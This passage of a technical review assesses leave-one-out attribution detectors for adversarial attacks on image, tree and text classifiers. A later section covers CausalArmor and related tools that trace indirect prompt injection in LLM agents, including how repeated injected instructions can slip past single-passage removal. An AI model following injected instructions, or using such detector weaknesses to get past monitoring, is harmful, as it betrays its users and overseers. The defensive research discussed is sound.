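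Using more layers helped against three of the four attacks, though the benefit depended on the classifier that combined the measurements. With a random forest, moving from ten outputs to many layers lowered the AUC for the Carlini–Wagner attack from 0.929 to 0.660. With XGBoost, it stayed at 0.956 in the same set of experiments. Al Bared and Nassar used default settings and found that tuning could improve the results noticeably. Their figures also vary between experiments, so small differences between versions are not very reliable. For example, the multi-layer version with XGBoost had an AUC of 0.763 against DeepFool in one table and 0.836 in another.

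Their main aim was to reduce the computation the method needs. Computing the attributions for 128 images took about a minute on a data-centre GPU, so they tried blacking out whole segments of an image instead of single pixels. One algorithm, SLIC, groups nearby pixels of similar colour. Set to 128 segments, it produced between 79 and 98 in their three examples, whereas each image has 1,024 pixels. The multi-layer AUC fell from 0.871 to 0.855 for FGSM, from 0.806 to 0.777 for PGD and from 0.984 to 0.946 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, but rose for DeepFool. With about a tenth as many pieces to remove, the method therefore lost little accuracy, at least on these small photographs.

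### Integrated Gradients instead of leave-one-out

Integrated Gradients is faster than leave-one-out on large images because the number of model runs doesn't grow with the number of pixels. In the appendix to their preprint, Yang and colleagues tested the IQR of its attributions on the CIFAR-10 ResNet against FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA attacks. It was less effective than LID, the Mahalanobis detector and ML-LOO. All three detectors also use hidden layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attribution method. Leave-one-out's advantage, mentioned earlier, is stronger evidence because it comes from the final output alone.

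Yang and colleagues present these results as curves without stating the AUCs, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. They also say that leave-one-out performed best among all attribution methods across different datasets, but the appendix compares it with only one other method, on one dataset and one network.

Bhusal and colleagues later tested the same Integrated Gradients score on a wider range of images. They call it U-LOO, with U for "unsupervised", although it involves no leave-one-out calculation. For each attack, they drew 1,000 correctly classified images and 1,000 adversarial ones, and repeated this ten times. They tested PGD separately from BIM, a similar attack that takes fewer steps and starts from the original image instead of a randomly altered copy. The ranges below cover four perturbation sizes, from 8/255 to 64/255, and the averages also include a fifth attack, Auto-PGD.

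| Images and network | FGSM | PGD | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.88–0.93 | 0.99 | 0.40–0.99 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.49–0.52 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.53–0.60 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.57–0.60 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.62–0.67 | 0.63–0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.60–0.69 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.15–0.19 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
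| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.60–0.62 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The score worked well on MNIST and hardly at all on the CIFAR-10 VGG network. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it tended to rank images altered by the Carlini–Wagner and BIM attacks as less likely to be adversarial than clean images. Reversing the score would correct that ranking, but on MobileNet it would also lower the AUC for the largest FGSM attack from 0.68 to 0.32.

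The score's results for PGD and BIM on ImageNet are oddly different, given how similar the two attacks are. At the smallest perturbation size, its AUC was 0.59 for PGD on both networks, but 0.19 and 0.15 for BIM. If the score measured a general instability around adversarial images, it should not depend so heavily on an attack's starting point and number of steps.

These results also conflict with the appendix by Yang and colleagues, who called Integrated Gradients competitive on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Bhusal and colleagues tested a ResNet trained on the same images and measured an AUC of 0.55 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, with a catch rate of 2.3% at the 1% setting. They used an $L_\infty$ version of the attack with a limit of 0.15, whereas the original minimised $L_2$ distance, which might explain some of the difference. But they also tried a small $L_2$ version of PGD on this network and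 got an AUC of only 0.52.

U-LOO uses a different attribution method from ML-LOO and leaves out both the hidden layers and the training, so these results are not a failed replication of ML-LOO. They do show that not every combination of attribution method and network gives adversarial images a wide spread of attributions.

### Larger images and vision transformers

No independent test of the full ML-LOO detector on ImageNet-sized photographs or vision transformers appears to have been published by December 2026. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. *ViTGuard* (2024), which proposes a detector for these networks, calls ML-LOO unsuitable because it takes too much computation. Vision transformers usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 features, so checking one image would take 150,529 runs,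 about 49 times as many as for a CIFAR-10 photograph. At 384 × 384 pixels, it would take more than 440,000.

That objection applies to removing one pixel value at a time. Removing segments, as Al Bared and Nassar did, would take perhaps a hundred runs. A transformer's own patches could also be removed, and a 224-pixel image has 196 patches that are 16 pixels wide. It is unknown whether the spread of such coarse attributions would reveal attacks on a transformer.

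Detectors designed for transformers have used other signals. *Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on differences in attention, the weights a transformer uses to relate image patches to each other. The detector's AUC exceeded 0.95 for each of six attacks on pre-trained vision transformers.

The closest replication from 2025 tested a different explanation-based detector, AmI, which strengthens the neurons that respond to recognisable parts of a face, weakens the others, and raises an alarm if the prediction changes. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) ran the original code with its default settings and detected 19% of one type of patch attack, where the developers had reported 97%. They could reproduce the published figures only by retuning one parameter for each attack, to values from 8 to 19 instead of the default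 60.

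## Does it carry over to boosted trees and random forests?

On trees, the leave-one-out score works well for a few combinations of data and model but is little better than guessing for most others. In one case it ranks nearly all inputs the wrong way round. The main evidence is a study that Devos and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ECML PKDD in 2023. They introduced their own detector, OC-score, and compared it with four existing methods, including the leave-one-out score.

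Tree ensembles remain a common choice for tabular data. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) gives health care and finance as examples of sensitive areas that use them. A detector that worked on any model without extra training would therefore be useful well beyond image classification.

### Why the score can run on trees

The leave-one-out score needs only the model's predictions, whereas most detectors for neural networks need gradients or hidden layers. Some other detectors also need only predictions, but they examine how these change when the input changes slightly. Devos and colleagues say that such detectors don't work well on trees, because a tree ensemble is a step function. Its output may stay constant around an input even when the decision boundary is close by.

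Small changes to a boosted-tree model's inputs can reveal little about the model. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked an XGBoost model that recognises phishing links. One of their attacks, ZOO, estimates the model's slope by changing each feature slightly and measuring how the model's error changes. Most of these changes crossed no threshold, so the estimates were close to zero and the attack moved the features in roughly random directions. The model's accuracy, averaged over a range of attack sizes, was 0.980, compared with 0.981 on unaltered inputs.

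The model was not robust. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that increase the error, reduced the average accuracy to 0.362. In a separate test, running ZOO for 200 steps instead of 20 left accuracy unchanged at 0.920.

Leave-one-out attribution avoids this problem by making a large change to the feature's value. Suppose an ensemble tests whether a feature is below 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, and its value in an input is 0.6. Lowering it to 0.59 crosses none of these thresholds, while setting it to 0 crosses all three.

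The method is also fast on trees. A digit image needs 785 predictions, and Devos and colleagues computed its score in 1.4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Images of clothing took 2.6 milliseconds, and inputs from the other datasets took less than 0.5. For comparison, Al Bared and Nassar needed about half a second per photograph on a data-centre GPU to compute attributions for a neural network.

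### Eight datasets and four attacks

Devos and colleagues used eight two-class datasets. The last column gives the share of examples in the larger class, which is the accuracy of always predicting that class.

| Dataset | Task | Features | Examples | Larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calhouse | Californian house prices above or below the median | 8 | 20,600 | 50% |
| electricity | Rising or falling electricity prices | 8 | 45,300 | 58% |
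| covtype | Type of forest cover | 54 | 581,000 | 51% |
| higgs | Signal or background in particle collisions | 33 | 250,000 | 66% |
| ijcnn1 | Data from a 2001 neural-network competition | 22 | 141,700 | 90% |
| mnist2v4 | Handwritten 2s and 4s | 784 | 13,800 | 51% |
| fmnist2v4 | Pictures of pullovers and coats | 784 | 14,000 | 50% |
| webspam | Spam and legitimate web pages | 254 | 350,000 | 61% |

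For each dataset, they trained an XGBoost ensemble, a random forest and a GROOT forest with the same number of trees, between 50 and 100. GROOT sensibly represents models that resist attack, because *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* found that it was one of two methods that clearly outperformed the rest relative to training time.

Devos and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, splitting each dataset into five parts and training on four of them, with each part serving once as the test set. This produced 120 ensembles. They attacked each ensemble separately, generating 500 adversarial examples with each of four methods, and added 2,000 randomly chosen normal inputs.

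All four methods measure perturbation size by $L_\infty$:

- LT-attack starts from an input that the model already assigns to the wrong class, and moves it step by step towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong.
- The Kantchelian attack finds the smallest change that flips the prediction. The original version solves a large optimisation problem, but Devos and colleagues used a binary search that is about ten times faster.
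- Veritas searches within a fixed distance of the original for the input on which the model is most confidently wrong.
- Cube makes random changes and keeps those that move the prediction towards the wrong class. It is the only one of the four that uses nothing but the model's predictions.

LT-attack and Kantchelian usually stop just past the decision boundary, while Veritas and Cube tend to produce examples that the model misclassifies with high confidence. Since each method contributes the same number of examples, the overall AUC is the average of the four methods' AUCs. An overall AUC near 0.5 could therefore mean that the score fails against every attack, or that it works well against some and ranks examples from others in the wrong order.

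### What the score achieved

The table gives the AUC of the leave-one-out score for all 24 combinations.

| Dataset | XGBoost | Random forest | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| calhouse | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| electricity | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| covtype | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| higgs | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| mnist2v4 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| fmnist2v4 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
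| webspam | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Only four results exceed 0.8, three of them for the handwritten digits, and ten are below 0.5. The standard deviation across the five folds was at most 0.04, so the choice of split doesn't explain the large differences in the table.

XGBoost has the highest AUC on every dataset except the digits, where the random forest does slightly better. Its AUC tends to rise with the number of features, from 0.55 and 0.61 with eight features to 0.93 with 254, although covtype is a clear exception. The forests show no such pattern. The random forest's AUC is 0.37 on calhouse, which has eight features, and 0.36 with 254 features.

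The score works best on the digits, but Devos and colleagues' comment that it tends to work best on image data does not hold for the clothing images. There, the random forest's AUC is 0.51, close to random guessing, and XGBoost's is 0.73, about the same as its 0.72 on particle collisions. Both image datasets have 784 greyscale pixels and two classes of about equal size, so neither the format nor the number of features can explain the difference between them.

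One difference is that pullovers and coats are harder to tell apart than 2s and 4s. In an earlier version of the study, with somewhat different settings, Devos and colleagues reported accuracies of 0.99 on the digits and 0.87 on the clothing for XGBoost, and 0.98 and 0.84 for random forests. A normal input that the model misclassifies is likely to lie near the decision boundary, where the attributions may be widely spread even without an attack. Devos and colleagues attacked only correctly classified inputs, but they don't mention restricting the normal inputs in the same way, so the clothing test sets probably contain many more ordinary mistakes than the digit test sets.

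This can't be the whole explanation. The score must also be worse at distinguishing attacked clothing from clothing that the model classifies correctly. Even if it separated them as well as it separates attacks from normal digits, and every ordinary mistake scored higher than every attack, the AUC would not fall as far as it did. With an accuracy of 0.87, XGBoost's AUC would fall from 0.89 to about 0.77, still above the measured 0.73. The random forest's would fall from 0.93 to about 0.78, far above the measured 0.51.

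MNIST digits were also the easy case for neural networks, both for ML-LOO and for the Integrated Gradients score that Bhusal and colleagues tested, so good results on digits are weak evidence that an attribution score will work on other datasets.

### The same web pages, a different model

The webspam results are the clearest sign that the score's success depends on more than the data. The score's AUC is 0.93 on XGBoost but 0.36 on a random forest trained on the same web pages, with the same features and number of trees. Someone who tested the score on XGBoost and then switched to a random forest would go from a good detector to one that tends to rate normal pages as more suspicious than attacks.

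The score's formula is the same for boosted trees and random forests, but the attacks differ because Devos and colleagues attacked each model separately. Flipping a more robust model's predictions takes larger changes. In the earlier version of the study, the median size of the smallest successful change on webspam was 0.0014 for XGBoost, 0.0041 for the random forest and 0.083 for GROOT. Comparing model families therefore also means comparing attacks of different sizes.

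The comparison is still fair, because real attackers would also adapt to the model they are attacking, and a defender needs to know how the score performs on those attacks. But this adaptation means the table can't separate the effect of the trees' structure from the effect of perturbation size.

Some of the GROOT forests were also poor classifiers, so a detector's performance on them may not carry over to more useful models. In the earlier version, GROOT's accuracy was 0.69 on higgs and 0.91 on ijcnn1, while always predicting the larger class would give 0.66 and 0.90. The 2023 study raised the maximum tree depth for ijcnn1 from 5 to 8, so that forest may have been more accurate, but the limit for higgs was 8 both times.

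### An AUC of 0.04

The lowest result in the table, 0.04 for GROOT on ijcnn1, is much further from random guessing than most of the others. It means that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input only about 4% of the time. The adversarial example's attributions are almost always less spread out, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues observed on images.

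Flagging high scores would do far worse than chance. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the median score of the whole test set, half of which is adversarial. If a share $a$ of the attacks scores above the median, the same share of the normal inputs must score below it. Each of those attacks outscores each of those normal inputs, and these pairs make up $a^2$ of all pairs of an attack and a normal input. The AUC is at least $a^2$, so $a^2 \le 0.04$ and $a \le 0.2$. The detector would catch at most a fifth of the attacks and flag at least four fifths of the normal inputs.

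Reversing the score would raise the AUC to 0.96. It would work for all four attack methods, because four AUCs that average 0.04 can't include one much above 0.16. It would probably also work after retraining, since the result varied by only 0.01 across five forests trained on different parts of the data.

To correct for the reversal, a defender has to know about it beforehand. They can't detect it from normal inputs alone, or predict it from just the dataset or the model family. On ijcnn1, the score isn't reversed for XGBoost, where the AUC is 0.62. Reversing the score for every GROOT forest would lower the AUC on the digits from 0.86 to 0.14.

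A defender could find the direction by attacking their own model and checking whether the adversarial examples score higher or lower than normal inputs. But the detector would then depend on known attacks, which the untrained score was supposed to avoid. Devos and colleagues did not test flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores. This would not require any attacks, but some of the permitted false alarms would come from the end of the score range where there are no attacks to find.

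Knowing the right direction would also help less than you might expect from the 0.04. Replacing every AUC below 0.5 in the table with 1 minus its value raises the number of results above 0.8 from four to five, adding only GROOT on ijcnn1. Two more results lie between 0.7 and 0.8, and the other 17 are all 0.66 or lower. So for most combinations, the leave-one-out score separates this mixture of attacks from normal inputs poorly in either direction, although choosing a different direction for each attack might do better.

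The attacks on this forest also barely fit the definition of an adversarial example, because they change the input so much. In the earlier version of the study, the smallest change that fooled GROOT on ijcnn1 had a median size of 0.32, nearly a third of a feature's full range, compared with 0.017 for XGBoost. Devos and colleagues note that some adversarial examples against the more robust models become outliers in the traditional sense.

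### What the experiment leaves open

All eight tasks have two classes. This suits GROOT, whose training Vos and Verwer designed for two-class problems, but it limits what we can conclude from the results about other models. For example, the digit test uses only 2s and 4s, so its AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 aren't directly comparable with the 1.000 that ML-LOO achieved on a network that recognised all ten digits.

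Devos and colleagues also used a single reference value, 0. If an attacker brightens a black background pixel in a digit image, setting it to 0 restores the original pixel and undoes that part of the attack. In a table of house prices, setting a feature to 0, its minimum, usually produces an extreme value. Replacing each feature with its average or using another measure of spread might give quite different results, but the study reports only the standard deviation with a reference value of 0.

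The study's largest omission is that it did not train a detector on examples of attacks, so it did not test an equivalent of the full ML-LOO method. Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to such examples, and its weights can be negative. Even with a single output to measure, such a regression would have learned from attacks on the GROOT forest that low scores on ijcnn1 are suspicious. With many outputs, it could also have combined signals that are weak or contradictory on their own.

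Later work on trees has tended to use other signals. In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani flag inputs that lie in or near regions where a small change could flip the model's prediction. They chose OC-score and GROOT, not the leave-one-out score, as the most relevant methods for comparison.

Some of this research still uses attributions. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) used SHAP, a family of attribution methods based on Shapley values, to study attacks on four tree-based models. They check whether an input's attributions are unusual for the class that the model predicts. Unlike a threshold on the spread, this check can flag attributions that are either too similar or too different, so the defender doesn't have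 to guess the direction in advance.

The test still has to distinguish attacks from harmless changes. Rajhans and Khawarev report that SHAP values on XGBoost drifted substantially even under ZOO, the attack that hardly affected the phishing model's accuracy. Their index divides the drift by its maximum, so it doesn't show how large the changes were. But if attributions do move this easily, unusual attributions may mean only that someone altered the input, not that the model misclassified it.

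## Does leaving out words expose attacks on text classifiers?

Leaving out words works well for detecting attacks that replace a few words in a news story or a long film review. It raises many false alarms on very short reviews. Most of the evidence concerns Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR), a detector that Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues introduced in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022).

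Mosca and colleagues studied attacks that replace words while keeping the sentence grammatical and, ideally, preserving its meaning. Because attackers try to replace as few words as possible, the researchers expected the wrong prediction to depend heavily on the replaced words.

### Words that decide the prediction

WDR replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and runs the classifier again. For word $i$ it records

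$$\text{WDR}_i = F(x_{(i)})_c - \max_{j\neq c} F(x_{(i)})_j$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the text with that word replaced, $F(x_{(i)})_j$ is the logit of class $j$, and $c$ is the class predicted for the intact text. This margin is the original prediction's lead over the next class. If it is negative, removing the word has changed the prediction.

In one example, a film review begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and later calls the film a "sick joke". The classifier correctly labels it negative. The attack changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the label becomes positive.

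| Word removed | Margin in the original | Margin in the altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing "tough" gives logits of −1.50 for the positive class and 2.14 for the negative class, so the margin is −3.64 and the label is correct again. Removing "silly" also restores the correct label. In the original review, no single removal in the table changes the label.

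With two classes, a margin $z$ corresponds to a probability of $\sigma(z)$, so the classifier was 98.2% confident in its wrong answer. Removing "tough" cut the probability of that answer to 2.6%. Removing "worst" from the original left the classifier 96.9% confident.

The margins for the altered review are also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.5 over these four words, compared with 1.5 for the original. But a measure of spread doesn't show whether any margin is negative, which WDR takes into account. Suppose one text has margins of 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another has 1, 1, 1 and −3. Their standard deviations are the same, but removing a word changes the prediction only in the second. ML-LOO's interquartile range would do even worse, since two decisive words in a 200-word review would barely affect it.

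WDR sorts the margins, adds zeros so that every list has the same length, and passes the list to a trained classifier. Sorting discards the words' positions, so a decisive word looks the same at the start of a review as at the end. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of sorting on a similar detector, which fills each gap with words suggested by a language model. On IMDb film reviews, sorting improved accuracy in all 16 combinations of detector, text classifier and attack, in one case from 88.3% to 94.6%.

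Mosca and colleagues also found that the first three margins in the sorted list influenced their detector most, and that negative values pointed to an attack. They suggest that the first three matter most because replacing two or three words is enough to fool the classifier in most cases.

### Results on reviews and news

Mosca and colleagues trained an XGBoost detector on 3,000 IMDb reviews, half of them altered by an attack called PWWS, which replaces influential words with synonyms. The attack targeted a DistilBERT classifier, a compact language model. They then used the detector, without retraining it, on other classifiers, texts and attacks.

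They compared it with FGWS, which replaces rare words with more common synonyms and raises an alarm if the classifier's confidence falls enough. Their main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They average it over the two classes, attacked and normal, so random guessing scores about 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

| Texts and classifier | Attack | WDR, F1 | WDR, attacks caught | FGWS, F1 |
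|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, DistilBERT | PWWS | 92.1 | 94.2% | 89.5 |
| IMDb, convolutional network | PWWS | 84.3 | 90.0% | 86.3 |
| AG News, DistilBERT | PWWS | 93.1 | 96.1% | 89.5 |
| Yelp, BERT | PWWS | 89.4 | 85.3% | 91.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | PWWS | 74.1 | 85.1% | 78.9 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT | TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.3% | 86.0 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT | BAE | 88.0 | 96.3% | 65.6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | BAE | 68.5 | 82.2% | 29.4 |

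The detector transferred well from film reviews to news, and from PWWS to TextFooler, another synonym attack. It did less well on BAE, which uses a language model to choose replacements that fit the context. All three attacks replace individual words, so they do not test transfer to a very different kind of attack, such as rewriting whole sentences.

FGWS had a higher F1 score than WDR in five of the 28 settings that Mosca and colleagues tried, all involving the PWWS attack. Three of the five are in the table, and the other two come from a second WDR detector, trained on news and tested on Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes. A likely explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that FGWS and PWWS both look up synonyms in the WordNet database, so FGWS can often undo the replacement.

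The two detectors' F1 scores may not be fully comparable. Those for FGWS seem to cover only the attacked class, which lowers the score of a detector that misses many attacks. If so, scoring both detectors the same way would shrink WDR's lead in detecting BAE attacks on Rotten Tomatoes from 39 points to about 20. FGWS would also score higher in a sixth setting, Rotten Tomatoes reviews altered by IGA, with about 73 to WDR's 70.4. IGA is an attack that improves its word replacements over many rounds of trial and selection.

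Later tests by other researchers support the good results on news and longer reviews. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked a BERT classifier with four word-replacement methods on AG News, IMDb and Yelp. WDR's AUC ranged from 0.953 to 0.975, and it caught at least 91% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Zhang and colleagues' results varied more with the classifier. Against PWWS on IMDb, WDR's accuracy was 94.6% for BERT but 80.1% for ALBERT, a related model.

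WDR also detects many attacks that misspell words, although Mosca and colleagues did not design it for them. Zhang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 80% to 95% against two such attacks on AG News and IMDb. Replacing a misspelled word removes its effect on the prediction, just as replacing a synonym does.

These results come from test sets in which half the texts are attacks. In another test on IMDb, Mosca and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold, which raised the share of attacks caught from 95.2% to 98.4% and the false alarm rate from 10.5% to 17.7%. If 100 texts in 10,000 were attacks, the detector would catch about three more attacks with the lower threshold but raise roughly 700 more false alarms.

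WDR runs the classifier once per word, plus once for the intact text. Zhu and colleagues found that checking 2,444 news articles took 384 seconds, about 43 times the 8.9 seconds needed to classify them. This is close to the expected ratio, since an article of the median length, 44 words, needs 45 runs. A film review of 215 words, the IMDb average, needs 216 runs, far fewer than the 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

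Attacks that continue well past the decision boundary may be harder to detect. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) did not test WDR in *ADDMU*, but they found that such attacks defeated two other text detectors.

### Why short reviews are harder

Mosca and colleagues attribute the drop on Rotten Tomatoes to its short reviews. A short review may contain only a few words that matter to the prediction, and removing one of them can have the same effect as removing a word planted by an attacker. For example, if a classifier labels "a dreary film with lovely costumes" as negative, removing "dreary" may well make the label positive, even though no attacker had altered the original sentence.

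The errors fit this explanation. WDR wrongly flagged an estimated 10% of normal IMDb reviews and 36% of normal Rotten Tomatoes reviews, based on the F1 scores and catch rates in the table. The share of PWWS attacks it caught changed much less, falling from 94% on IMDb to 85% on Rotten Tomatoes.

Training on much longer reviews could also have hurt the detector's performance, but it does not fully explain the result. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) trained a separate WDR detector for each dataset and tested it on equal numbers of normal texts and PWWS attacks. Depending on the text classifier, WDR's accuracy was 92–94% on AG News, 80–88% on IMDb and only 56–77% on Rotten Tomatoes, where FGWS achieved 82–84%.

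Length alone can't explain the differences in WDR's performance. AG News articles average 43 words, about a fifth of the IMDb average, yet WDR does at least as well on them. A plausible reason, which none of these experiments tested, is that a sports story usually contains several words about sport, so the others still identify the topic if one is removed, whereas the sentiment of a short review may depend on a single adjective.

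Ordinary classification errors may add to the problem. Rusert's text classifiers correctly labelled 85–89% of unaltered Rotten Tomatoes reviews, compared with 94–95% of AG News articles. The less certain a classifier is about unaltered texts, the more often removing one word will change its prediction.

Zhu and colleagues describe a similar problem with detectors that use gradients to find important words. The important words in an attacked text are often the attacker's replacements, but in a normal text they carry the meaning. When such a detector masked more words, it raised more false alarms. Their detector, RTD-Guard, instead masks the five words that look most out of place in context and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. It had a higher AUC than WDR in 11 of 12 tests and needed only two runs of the classifier, but all the texts were longer than the Rotten Tomatoes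 reviews.

### Using Shapley values

Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) took a related approach in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*. They estimated Shapley values for the first 100 words of each text and trained several kinds of detector on them. Unlike leave-one-out scores, Shapley values can assign importance to two words that duplicate each other.

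Against PWWS, the best detector for each dataset had an F1 score of 0.96 on IMDb, 0.94 on Yelp, 0.91 on AG News and 0.77 on SST-2, whose film-review extracts average 20 words. Each detector was tested on the kind of text it was trained on, so the low score on SST-2 is further evidence that attacks on short texts are hard to detect even when the dataset does not change.

The Shapley detectors transferred poorly. One trained on IMDb scored 0.56 on SST-2, and one trained on SST-2 scored 0.42 on IMDb. Unlike WDR, they received the values in word order, so they may have learned patterns tied to particular positions. Huber and colleagues did not test whether sorting the values would help.

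### Removing parts of a language model's prompt

A language model's prompt can contain web pages, emails and other material that the user did not write. If an attacker hides instructions in this material, the model may follow them instead of the user's request. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is particularly serious for agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending messages or changing files.

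Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use leave-one-out removal to find the passage responsible. When an agent is about to take a potentially harmful action $Y$, their system removes the user's request and each piece of outside material in turn. The influence of a part $X$ of the full context $C$ is

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y\mid C) - \log P(Y\mid C\backslash X)$$

divided by the length of the proposed action. With the default setting, the system raises an alarm if any outside passage has more influence than the user's request. For example, if removing the request lowers the score by 0.1 and removing an email lowers it by 0.8, the system flags the email. This comparison takes place within a single prompt, so it does not require a cut-off learned from other prompts, as WDR and ML-LOO do.

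After an alarm, another language model rewrites the suspicious passage to remove any instructions. The system also deletes the agent's later reasoning, which may repeat the instructions, and asks the agent to choose an action again. Many commercial models don't output the probabilities needed for the calculation, so Kim and colleagues estimate them with a smaller model.

They tested the system on simulated shopping tasks in which an attacker could read the conversation and alter the product catalogue. The system reduced the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. Without attacks, it lowered the agent's task completion rate from 73.6% to 71.0% and made the agent take 38% longer. PiGuard, a trained injection detector, reduced the attack success rate to 5.6%, but the agent then completed only 55.1% of its tasks when there was no attack. These figures measure the whole defence,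 including the rewriting, so they do not show how accurately leave-one-out removal identifies injected passages.

Removing one passage at a time could miss an instruction that appears in several places, because the remaining copies may still produce the same action. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their test could miss influence spread across passages, and suggest measuring groups of passages together. *TracLLM* (2025) compared leave-one-out removal with Shapley values and a third method for tracing injected instructions that appeared one, three or five times, and none of the three was consistently the best.

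The opposite approach is to keep one passage and remove all the others. *PromptLocate* (2025), a method for locating injected text, defines attribution scores for both approaches. Keeping a single passage could reveal each copy of a repeated instruction, but it would miss an instruction that only works when two passages appear together.

Removing a word can also change how a model represents the remaining words. *InGuard* (2026) replaces words one at a time to find harmful content in requests for images. Because of this effect, it treats each score as only a rough guide to the replaced word's harmfulness. The same caution applies to WDR, because DistilBERT's representation of each word also depends on the words around it.

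Long prompts make the number of runs a problem again, because testing every token (a word or part of a word) in a 100,000-token prompt would require 100,000 runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate all the leave-one-out values together. The number of runs grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ for a permitted error proportional to $\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs.

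Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one, and the method needs the model's gradients, so a defender who can see only the model's outputs cannot use it. It also assumes that the output changes smoothly as the weight of each token is gradually reduced. Liaw and colleagues found evidence for this assumption in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and tested the method on a retrieval task. They did not test it on injected instructions, where removing one passage can abruptly change the model's action.

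## What happens as the attack moves farther from the original?

On boosted trees, the leave-one-out score generally gets worse as attacks grow larger and the model becomes more confident in its mistakes. In contrast, ML-LOO trained on attacks of mixed confidence catches most very confident attacks and misses most of those near the decision boundary. These findings are compatible, but explaining them requires separating the size of the attacker's change from the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

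A steep model can be confidently wrong after a small change to its input. The three-feature model used earlier computes $z = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 2x_3 - 1$, which gives 1.6 for the input (0.8, 0.5, 0.4). If an attacker moves every feature by 0.3 in the most damaging direction, $z$ falls by 2.1 to −0.5, and the model is 62% confident in the wrong class. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 10 leaves the decision boundary in the same place, but the same attack then gives $z = -5$ and 99.3% confidence in the wrong class.

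### Two and five times the smallest change

Devos and colleagues (2022) compared the closest attacks with attacks limited to two and five times the median closest distance. They calculated that median separately for each dataset and model type, and generated all the attacks with Veritas. Each of the three test sets had 500 attacks and 2,500 normal inputs, or about 1,000 normal inputs for the two smallest datasets.

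On XGBoost, the leave-one-out score generally detected the closest attacks well and did worse on more distant ones. On random forests and GROOT, it did very badly on several datasets, including covtype and ijcnn1. The study plots the AUCs for each distance but doesn't list their values, so readers can only roughly estimate how steep the decline was.

The paper gives the median distances. The third column below is five times the second. Spambase is a collection of emails, and the other datasets appeared in earlier sections.

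| Dataset | XGBoost, median | XGBoost, five times | Random forest, median | GROOT, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 0.032 | 0.16 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| spambase | 0.0021 | 0.011 | 0.0026 | 0.05 |
| covtype | 0.014 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| higgs | 0.0051 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.16 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.017 | 0.085 | 0.036 | 0.32 |
| mnist2v4 | 0.032 | 0.16 | 0.0098 | 0.4 |
| fmnist2v4 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.018 |
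| webspam | 0.0014 | 0.007 | 0.0041 | 0.083 |

"Distant" is a relative term here. On covtype, the limit for the most distant attacks on XGBoost is 0.07, less than the median closest attack on the random forest, at 0.08. On six of the eight datasets, the XGBoost limit is also less than the median closest attack on GROOT. The decline on XGBoost therefore doesn't mean that the score fails beyond some fixed distance. In the examples Devos and colleagues show, XGBoost was very confident in its wrong answers at five times the median, although the changes were tiny and, on the clothing images, hard to see.

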